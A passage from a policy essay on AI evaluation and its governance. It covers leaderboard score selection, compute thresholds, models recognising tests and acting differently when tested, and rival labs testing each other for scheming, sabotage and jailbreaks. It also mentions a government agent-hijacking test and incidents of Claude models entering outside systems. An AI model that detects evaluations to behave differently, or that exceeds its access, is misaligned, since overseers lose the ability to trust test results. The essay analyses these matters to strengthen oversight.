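The win rate rose by 112%, while general knowledge slipped slightly. The model had apparently become better at pleasing the Arena's judges but not at much else.

### Raising a score by luck

Private testing can raise a developer's published score even if the developer learns nothing from it. Suppose a developer has variants of a model that are equally good, with a true score of 1200, and luck moves each measured score up or down by 10 points with equal probability. A single variant scores 1200 on average. A developer that tests two variants and publishes the higher score gets 1210 unless both score 1190, which happens a quarter of the time, so its published score averages 1205.

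Real errors are closer to a bell curve. The table shows the average highest score if errors follow that curve, for standard errors of 10 and 5 points. Reducing the standard error from 10 points to 5 would take about four times as many votes.

| Equally good variants tested | Standard error of 10 | Standard error of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1200 | 1200 |
| 2 | 1206 | 1203 |
| 10 | 1215 | 1208 |
| 27 | 1220 | 1210 |
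| 50 | 1222 | 1211 |

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real Arena by submitting the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine others between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the gap between the identical models was within the margin of error. That's correct, but a developer that can choose which score to publish can pick one where the error is in its favor. LMArena had a stronger argument about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation, and their paper reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another, which can't both be right. LMArena replied that the simulation's spread of scores was arbitrary, and put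 the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The last row of the table gives the same figure for a standard error of 5.

LMArena also said the 112% gain was on ArenaHard rather than the Arena itself, where humans vote. It denied having a secret policy, since it had published rules on unreleased models in March 2024 and any developer could test as many as the site had room for. It argued that testing many variants helps developers find their best model, which is a real improvement if the variants differ. LMArena said the paper wrongly put open models' share at 8.8% when it was 40.9%, but this dispute was mostly about definitions. The 8.8% covers only fully open-source models, and adding open-weight models brings the paper's figure to 38.6%.

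The operators have since changed their rules considerably. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, if a developer wants a score at launch for a model still available only on Arena, it must confirm in writing that it will release the same model it tested. If the released model differs, Arena removes it from the leaderboard. Arena treats scores from anonymous testing as preliminary until enough new votes come in, which deals with the luck in the table because nobody selected the new votes. Arena also lists the models it has retired. Developers can still test multiple variants and keep the losing scores private, although Singh and colleagues wanted the number of variants limited and every result published.

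The Arena's operators could make these changes within months, without legislation, because developers wanted to be on the leaderboard. But the episode started with a competitor that had the data and the motive to investigate, and not every benchmark will have such a competitor.

### Laws that depend on the tests

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) expects signers to use at least the "state of the art" in most cases, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), this means that developers testing a model must try to bring out everything it can do, for instance by giving it tools and more computing time, and must minimize the chance that it deceives them. The code therefore depends on researchers' current idea of a good test. SB 53 also relies on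 the field, since developers choose their own tests.

Legislators also have to decide which models the law covers, and they have mostly based this on the amount of computation used in training. A benchmark score would be awkward to use, because a developer could dispute the test or make its model underperform. A common way to estimate training computation is to multiply the number of weights in the model by the number of pieces of text it trained on, and then by 6. For the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights and about 15.6 trillion pieces of text, this gives about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. That is above the EU's threshold for its strictest duties but below California's.

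*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimates how many models exceed each threshold.

| Threshold in operations | Where it applies | Models above it in April 2025 | Forecast for the end of 2028 (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | About 30 | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 | SB 53, and President Biden's revoked order of 2023 | 2 | 81 (45–148) |

The drafters of the EU code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would face these duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare local companies, and that experts including Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. The European Commission can change the threshold by itself, but by April 2026 it still hadn't committed to doing so,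 according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.

No single training threshold can exclude old models that are no longer especially capable and still catch the small models that are. Raising it would exclude the old models but miss more of the small ones, while lowering it would catch more small models along with hundreds of harmless ones. Small models can be this capable because better data and algorithms let developers get the same ability from less training, and because developers can have a model work longer on each question. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 operations of training in one design might need only 10^24 in another that compensates with more computation while answering. It found no threshold that counts this later computation.

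Companies can also get around a threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that regulators have no independent technical way to check reported training compute, or to detect attempts to avoid the threshold by distilling a model or splitting up a training run. The definition in AGORA's copy of SB 53 doesn't mention the computation behind another model whose answers a developer trains on.

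*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sensibly treats compute as a first filter for finding models that need closer examination. That examination consists largely of tests, so a law that uses this filter still depends on benchmarks.

### When a score gains legal weight

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once governments try to use them for control. The popular version, Goodhart's law, is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

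Car emissions are an example of how a test can become less accurate when rules depend on it. Governments attached taxes and limits to official carbon dioxide figures, and manufacturers learned to prepare cars for the test. According to the International Council on Clean Transportation, new European cars emitted about 9% more carbon dioxide on the road than in official tests in 2001, and about 42% more in 2015. Volkswagen went further by installing software that detected laboratory tests and fully switched on the controls for another pollutant only during them, which it admitted in 2015.

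AI models can increasingly recognize a test too. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) cite Anthropic's 2025 report that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it was being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. In *EvalDetectBench*, they asked 12 models to tell records of tests from records of real use. A model's score is roughly the chance that it rates a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors.

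This measures whether models can spot a test when asked. It doesn't show that they do so unprompted, or that they then behave differently. *SayDo* (2026), which tested models on hazardous tasks including robot control, has some evidence on behavior. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of cases when it voiced suspicion that it was being tested, and in 39% otherwise. Two other open-weight models showed the same pattern. But suspicion didn't seem to systematically influence what models did. In one case, a model reasoned that it was probably in a test and that the right answer might be to refuse, but still carried out the instruction. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), based on 37 open models, warns that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

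Giving a benchmark legal weight could make this worse even if nobody intends to cheat. If a company can't release a model until it passes a behavior test, the company will keep adjusting the model until it passes. Some adjustments will make the model safer, and others will make it better at recognizing the test. Both raise the score, so the company may not know it has trained a model to recognize the test, whereas Volkswagen's engineers knew they had built software to detect emissions tests.

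### Remedies and their costs

Outsiders can keep the test questions secret and run the test themselves. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, argues that independent testers also avoid conflicts of interest, including over which risks to test for. But other researchers can't check the quality of a secret test, and a developer that runs the model on its own computers can see the questions and train on them later. Somebody therefore has to keep writing new questions, which is expensive. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself and restrict their access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit had 36 people when those powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

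Developers could also register an evaluation in advance, stating which tests they will run, on how many variants, with how many attempts, and what result would count as dangerous. In medicine, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) looked at large heart and circulation trials funded by one US institute. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 showed that the treatment worked, compared with 2 of the 25 published later, when researchers had to declare their main outcome beforehand. Other changes, such as better ordinary care, may explain part of the drop. Medical journals began refusing unregistered trials in 2005 and Congress made registration compulsory for many trials in 2007, so here the norm and the law seem to have supported each other. Registration would make AI testing somewhat less flexible, since testers often discover the most worrying behavior by following up something unexpected.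 They could still report such findings if they marked them as unplanned.

Publishing the test settings is easier and would show readers how many attempts a model had, which tools it used, and how long it worked on each question. Publishing the questions too would make some tests easier to train for or recognize, and the details of a test on biological weapons might help somebody build such a weapon. A reasonable compromise is to publish the settings and keep the questions private. Li and colleagues also want developers to report how easily models recognize each test, which would help readers decide how much to trust a good result.

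A law can require outside evaluators or even name them. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) explains that the EU code requires qualified outside evaluators unless the developer has shown that the model is comparably safe or can't find any after reasonable efforts. The second exception reflects a shortage of evaluators. An earlier version of SB 53 required yearly audits but delayed them until 2030 to give a young auditing industry time to grow, according to a California Assembly analysis. Legislators then dropped the audits to address opponents' concerns. If a statute named a single evaluator, that evaluator's preferred tests would also become very hard to replace, and developers would learn to please the evaluator.

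### Better measurement or better gaming

As with the emissions figures, researchers could find out whether regulation improves AI measurement by comparing scores on the tests developers use for legal purposes with scores on fresh, private tests of the same abilities and similar difficulty. In an invented example, the average on the official tests rises from 60 to 80 after a law takes effect, while the average on fresh tests rises from 58 to 65. The gap grows from 2 points to 15, so about 13 of the 20 points gained are probably specific to the official tests. If both averages rose by similar amounts, the models would really have changed.

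Tests for dangerous abilities need the opposite check, because developers benefit from low scores. If outsiders regularly drew stronger abilities out of a model than its developer had, the developer's tests would be too weak, intentionally or not. To check tests of behavior, researchers could compare how often a model acts unsafely in tests and in monitored real use. That would be the nearest equivalent to testing the car on the road, but most of the data is available only to developers.

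Developers may also get around the new rule by shifting their efforts to whatever it doesn't measure. In France, where many labor rules begin at 50 employees, economists have found an unusually large number of companies with 49. A cluster of models trained with just under 10^26 operations would suggest similar avoidance, especially if their developers were using much more computation on each answer. Researchers would need reliable figures for training compute to detect such a cluster.

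## Whether rival developers can test each other's models without legal backing

Checking a developer's scores independently requires people who can test a frontier model well, and many of them work for the developer's rivals. A rival has good reason to look hard for faults, but it also has reason to exaggerate them and to copy whatever it learns. OpenAI and Anthropic tried testing each other's models in 2025, and developers have since turned mostly to outside evaluators and governments.

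### The 2025 exercise

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on models the other had already released. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some safeguards on their own models that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI (2025) reports that it otherwise used the Claude models through Anthropic's public API, as paying customers do.

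OpenAI's tests covered four kinds of behavior.

| What OpenAI tested | Main result |
|---|---|
| Following the operator's instructions when a user tries to override them | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored perfectly at protecting a password |
| Resisting jailbreaks | The Claude models did less well than o3 and o4-mini |
| Avoiding invented facts | The Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time; o3 and o4-mini refused less but made more errors |
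| Avoiding scheming, such as deceiving people to reach a goal | o3 and Sonnet 4 did best overall |

Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), sabotage, self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), no model appeared seriously misaligned, and o3 was the most robust of OpenAI's models. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, for example by giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

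OpenAI warned against treating the results as a ranking, since each company knew its own models much better than its rival's. Its testers had also written some of the hostile conversations to break particular OpenAI models, then replayed them word for word to Claude, so the tests could easily have missed weaknesses specific to Claude. In one jailbreak test, the Claude models matched o3 once OpenAI allowed for mistakes by its automatic grader. Both companies used deliberately difficult artificial scenarios, which don't show how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use.

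The exercise put little strain on the relationship between OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI found that Anthropic's criticisms generally matched problems it was already working on. By the time the two companies published their results, OpenAI had launched GPT-5, which it said had improved on several of those problems. A company can discuss faults in an older model much more easily than faults in one it is about to release.

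Commercial rivalry caused more trouble than the findings did. Shortly after the research, Anthropic cut off another OpenAI team's access to Claude, claiming that OpenAI had broken terms that forbid using Claude to improve competing products. TechCrunch's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* reports that OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba called the two events unrelated. Nicholas Carlini, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wanted OpenAI's safety researchers to keep their access to Claude.

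The restriction on competing products is hard to apply to safety tests. A company that learns how a rival's model resists jailbreaks can use that knowledge to make its own product safer and therefore more competitive. Anthropic could reasonably allow the tests and forbid training on Claude's answers, but it would have to trust OpenAI not to train on the answers it collected.

### Cooperation without a penalty

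There is no public sign that the two companies have repeated the exchange. *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* (The Information, September 2026) reported that they had come close to a new agreement. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) adds that the deal reached the contract stage before the companies abandoned it "for unknown reasons". Ehsan relies on a podcast's summary of the reporting, so this account can't establish which company withdrew or why.

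Helmke and Levitsky distinguish a norm from a habit by whether people are punished for breaking it. Nobody seems to have punished either company for letting the deal end, so by that standard mutual testing is cooperation between two companies and not yet a norm. Prominent people want it to become one. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Elon Musk called for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several Chinese companies to let rivals test their models before release. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft called cross-testing "the smartest safety idea in months".

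Developers can also test rivals' models without any exchange. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic ran simulations of misbehavior on its own models and on models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Such testing needs no agreement beyond a customer account, but it is limited to models that are already available, and the rival has no obligation to relax its safeguards or respond to the findings.

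Musk also identified a reason for companies to refuse. If a rival warned a developer in writing about a danger and the developer released the model anyway, the developer's legal liability "would be enormous". Ehsan argues that this makes voluntary testing unstable, because the first company to agree creates a record that plaintiffs can use, while a company that stays out doesn't. The argument is sound as long as testing is rare. If most developers accepted testing, a court could apply the reasoning in *The T.J. Hooper* and treat a refusal as a failure to take reasonable care.

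### What antitrust law forbids

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2026) explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price fixing, as automatically illegal. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harms.

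An agreement only to test each other's models would probably survive that comparison. An agreement on what to do with the results would be harder to defend. If two developers promised not to release a model until each had answered the other's concerns, they would be limiting what they sell, and Felstead notes that courts regard limits on output as a classic restraint of trade.

Public safety is a weak defense against an antitrust claim. The National Society of Professional Engineers once barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978 because antitrust law doesn't let companies justify restricting competition by claiming that competition itself is harmful. An AI developer would be making much the same argument if it defended a joint delay by saying competition makes everyone careless.

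Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may have limited the 2025 exercise to public models, but the need to protect trade secrets would explain it equally well. No company wants its main competitor to see an unreleased product, even if the law allows it.

The Sherman Act's ban on restraining trade applies to agreements, which gives companies a reason to keep their cooperation informal. A developer that decides by itself to delay a model is usually safe, even if a rival then does the same for its own reasons. If the two companies put a joint delay in a contract, they create the evidence a plaintiff needs, but the contract would also let outsiders check whether they kept their word. Staying informal doesn't fully protect them, because courts can infer an agreement from private discussions followed by matching behavior.

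Coordination between rival developers can lead to lawsuits. In September 2026, a plaintiff accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, of illegally coordinating to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Private plaintiffs who win antitrust cases can recover three times their losses. If an illegal slowdown cost 10 million subscribers $10 each, the companies could owe $300 million.

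Government encouragement wouldn't necessarily protect the developers from antitrust liability. The White House accord asks its signers to meet regularly to set safety standards, but a president can't suspend the Sherman Act through an accord. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies that had propped up gasoline prices, although the companies argued that federal officials had known about and approved the practice.

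Companies have also had less official guidance since the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. The agencies began asking for advice on a replacement in February 2026, according to the American Action Forum. A company can request an opinion on a specific plan, but the answer often takes months, which is too slow if researchers have just found a dangerous flaw that may affect several models.

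### The Frontier Model Forum

The developers share information about risks mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. Neither SpaceXAI nor any startup is a member, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026).

The forum's director, Chris Meserole, told Congress that antitrust concerns had limited even its work on distillation. Several companies sharing information might recognize a large operation that each may see only as a few suspicious accounts. He testified that members had cautiously discussed how to identify distillation but "have not had a conversation about how to counter it".

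This is the best evidence that antitrust law discourages cooperation the companies actually want, since they all lose when a foreign competitor copies their models. Their complaints about mutual safety testing are less convincing, because fear of antitrust law is also an excuse for not helping a rival. The Just Security article acknowledges that competition and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation, and it discloses that its authors helped develop the proposal behind the bill it recommends.

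### The Schiff-Banks bill

U.S. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* on July 23, 2026. The bill would let companies exchange information and assistance to deal with certain AI security risks without violating antitrust law. The permitted purposes expressly include testing and evaluation. Companies could also agree to delay or limit the training, testing or release of AI if they first told the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division in writing what the risk was and how far the restriction would go.

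A company relying on the exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith and that no more than an "insubstantial part" of the action served another purpose. It would also need internal controls to limit other uses of what it received. The department wouldn't have to approve a joint delay in advance, but it could ask a court to stop one that was likely to increase overall risk.

The bill would cover only some of the tests OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models in 2025. It lists six kinds of risk, including theft by China and other named countries, help with weapons, damage to critical infrastructure, and loss of human control. Tests for scheming and jailbreak tests that involve weapons would fit fairly well. Tests for sycophancy and invented facts mostly wouldn't, though companies could keep running those under existing law, as they did before.

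The bill would also do little to create a norm. Its protection for sharing information and assistance doesn't extend to boycotts, so developers couldn't rely on it if they jointly cut off a company that refused testing. Each could still decide separately to stop cooperating. Joint penalties can be risky. In 1959 the New York Stock Exchange ordered its members to remove their direct telephone lines to two Texas securities firms, without giving the firms an explanation or hearing. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled that the exchange had violated antitrust law.

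Secrecy is another weakness. The Justice Department would have to withhold companies' notices from the public, so customers might never learn that a model was late because rivals had agreed to delay it. Some secrecy makes sense when a notice describes an unfixed danger, but the bill doesn't provide for publishing even a summary after the danger has passed.

PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)* (2026) shows that the Senate referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced. Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides introduced a companion bill in the House, and AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) lists five Republican and four Democratic cosponsors for the House bill. In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had tried to attach an exemption to the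 annual defense bill.

The bill's supporters include Google, the Heritage Foundation and the advocacy group Encode, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026). Sunny Gandhi of Encode argued that once companies could coordinate without legal risk, they would "lose the excuse for staying silent". If the bill passed and developers still declined to test each other's models, that would suggest antitrust law wasn't the main obstacle.

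AI companies have also asked Congress and regulators for a much broader exemption that would let them slow development together. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at once (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). But he doesn't oppose all help for cooperating companies, since he had dissented from the decision to withdraw the old guidelines.

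Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. That seems about right for mutual testing, which carries little legal risk by itself. Guidance is less useful for joint delays because it doesn't stop private plaintiffs from suing. Cybersecurity companies had the same problem. In 2014 the agencies announced that antitrust law shouldn't prevent companies from sharing information about threats, but Congress still found it necessary to pass an exemption the following year.

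### Government testers

Testers who don't sell a competing model avoid some of these problems. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give a US government institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major models before and after release. Both have also worked with the UK AI Security Institute. In 2025 the US institute found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. When its testers combined these flaws with a way of hijacking the agent, about half of their attempts to take over the computer it was using succeeded. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

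Government testers can offer expertise that a company lacks, such as classified knowledge about weapons, and they don't depend on the developer for income. But a government can be in a dispute with a developer, as the Pentagon is with Anthropic, and it may care more about national advantage than about warning the public.

Access also remains largely voluntary. The UK institute reported an incident during its tests of Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic promised to examine it. In September, Anthropic decided not to submit the next version, Mythos 5.1, to the institute. The decision may have been unrelated to the incident, but it shows that a developer can stop sending models to a government tester without breaking any law.

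### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators have roughly an employee's access, so they can see much more than a rival or a customer can, including how researchers react to test results and what unreleased models can do. In September, Anthropic named Faculty, the AI arm of the consulting company Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic pays Faculty, though it acknowledged in announcing the arrangement that evaluation shouldn't work this way.

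Both Amodei and OpenAI had promised that evaluators could publish their main findings freely. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that both companies still wanted strict control over publication until at least October 5, according to two people familiar with the talks. The companies feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to competitors. Proposals included having employees watch the evaluators and forbidding evaluators from working at two developers at once.

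The second proposal would protect secrets but make the evaluations less useful. An evaluator who has only worked inside Anthropic can say whether the company follows its own policy, but will struggle to say how its security compares with OpenAI's.

Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before decided their own methods, their findings and what to publish. It reserves the right to review and approve reports by new firms while those firms learn how its models work. OpenAI said it removes secret details but doesn't want to approve whole reports, and that evaluators can disclose when it has made large cuts. Readers can discount a report if the evaluators disclose large cuts, but they may never learn that a report exists if a company can veto it.

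Anthropic's agreement with METR has clearly better terms than OpenAI offered for the Hugging Face attack, where METR was allowed 18 days of evidence. For an investigation of the incidents in which Claude models entered outside systems, Anthropic promised METR transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and let employees share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks.

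METR has also shown what outsiders can learn from a company's internal data. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speedup to AI helping with the research. Outsiders could have noticed the faster improvement from public tests, but they could hardly have worked out the reason without seeing how Anthropic's researchers used AI.

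Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. The concern is reasonable, since a detailed account of what made research faster would be useful to any competitor. But other researchers can't check how METR reached its estimate or whether different assumptions would change it. They have to trust METR, which depends on Anthropic for access. A second evaluator could examine the unredacted evidence and publish only whether it agreed. This would expose few additional secrets and give readers a second judgment to rely on.

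METR still published criticism of Anthropic, saying in a separate review that month that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Anthropic was still naming METR among its outside evaluators at the end of November, so the relationship survived at least this much criticism.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change a company's behavior "without a complementary suite of tools", including common measurement standards, ways to tell other affected parties about a failed test, and a duty to correct the problem. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) warns against assuming that access alone will produce useful results.

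### A regulator run by the industry

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body that would test advanced models before deployment. Rubio-Licht, citing CNN, traces the talks to a July 2026 essay by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who proposed a body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organization that writes rules for American brokerage firms, inspects them, and can fine or expel them.

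FINRA, however, relies on the state for its authority. Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities with the public to join, and the Securities and Exchange Commission approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties. A brokerage can't escape a fine by resigning and carrying on as before. An AI self-regulatory body without similar legal backing would lose its power over any developer that left.

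A shared body would still have some advantages over mutual testing. Its staff could compare companies without passing one company's secrets to another, and apply the same tests to all of them. Its independence would depend on who paid for it and chose its leaders. If the three largest developers controlled the board, smaller companies could reasonably worry that the tests would be designed around those developers' methods.

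| Arrangement | What the testers can reach | What threatens their independence |
|---|---|---|
| Rival developers, as in 2025 | Public models with some safeguards relaxed | Rivalry, or a shared wish to avoid embarrassment |
| US and UK government institutes | Some unreleased models | Politics, and the developer's freedom to refuse |
| Embedded evaluators | Roughly what an employee can see | Payment by the developer and its control over reports |
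| METR's assessment of Anthropic | Internal data on research | Reliance on Anthropic for future access |
| Proposed industry body | Models before deployment | Funding and control by its largest members |

The evaluators with the deepest access generally depend most on the developer's goodwill. A law could make them less dependent by giving them a right to access models and publish their findings, and by having someone other than the developer choose the evaluators.

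### After a bad result

American accounting firms reviewed each other's work for about 25 years before a scandal discredited the system. Around the end of 2001, Deloitte & Touche gave a favorable report on the quality controls of its rival Arthur Andersen, just as Andersen's client Enron was collapsing in a major accounting fraud. In 2002 Congress created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The large firms had cooperated throughout, but apparently did not review each other strictly enough.

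AI developers could mistake continued cooperation for evidence that mutual testing works. A developer that expects its own model to be tested next has a reason to word its criticism gently, so continued cooperation is poor evidence unless the testers have found something serious. Suppose two companies test each other's models once a year, and one exchange in ten produces a serious finding. They would have about a 59% chance of going five years without one, so five years of cooperation wouldn't reveal much about how they would respond to a serious finding.

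A more convincing test would start with a model that its developer was about to release. The rival would have to find a fault serious enough to delay the launch or drive away customers, and publish it without needing the developer's approval. If the developer then gave the same rival equally good access to its next model without being legally required to, reciprocity would have held. In the repeated-game model, a damaging report raises the immediate reward for quitting, which may be why continued cooperation is difficult.

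Government testers or embedded evaluators could test the same models separately to check whether the rivals were being honest with each other. If they regularly found serious faults that the rival's report left out, the exchange would have lasted only because its reports were no longer useful. If a developer withdrew after a bad report, and researchers then turned down its job offers or other developers separately stopped sharing information with it, mutual testing would have become a norm even though that exchange had failed.
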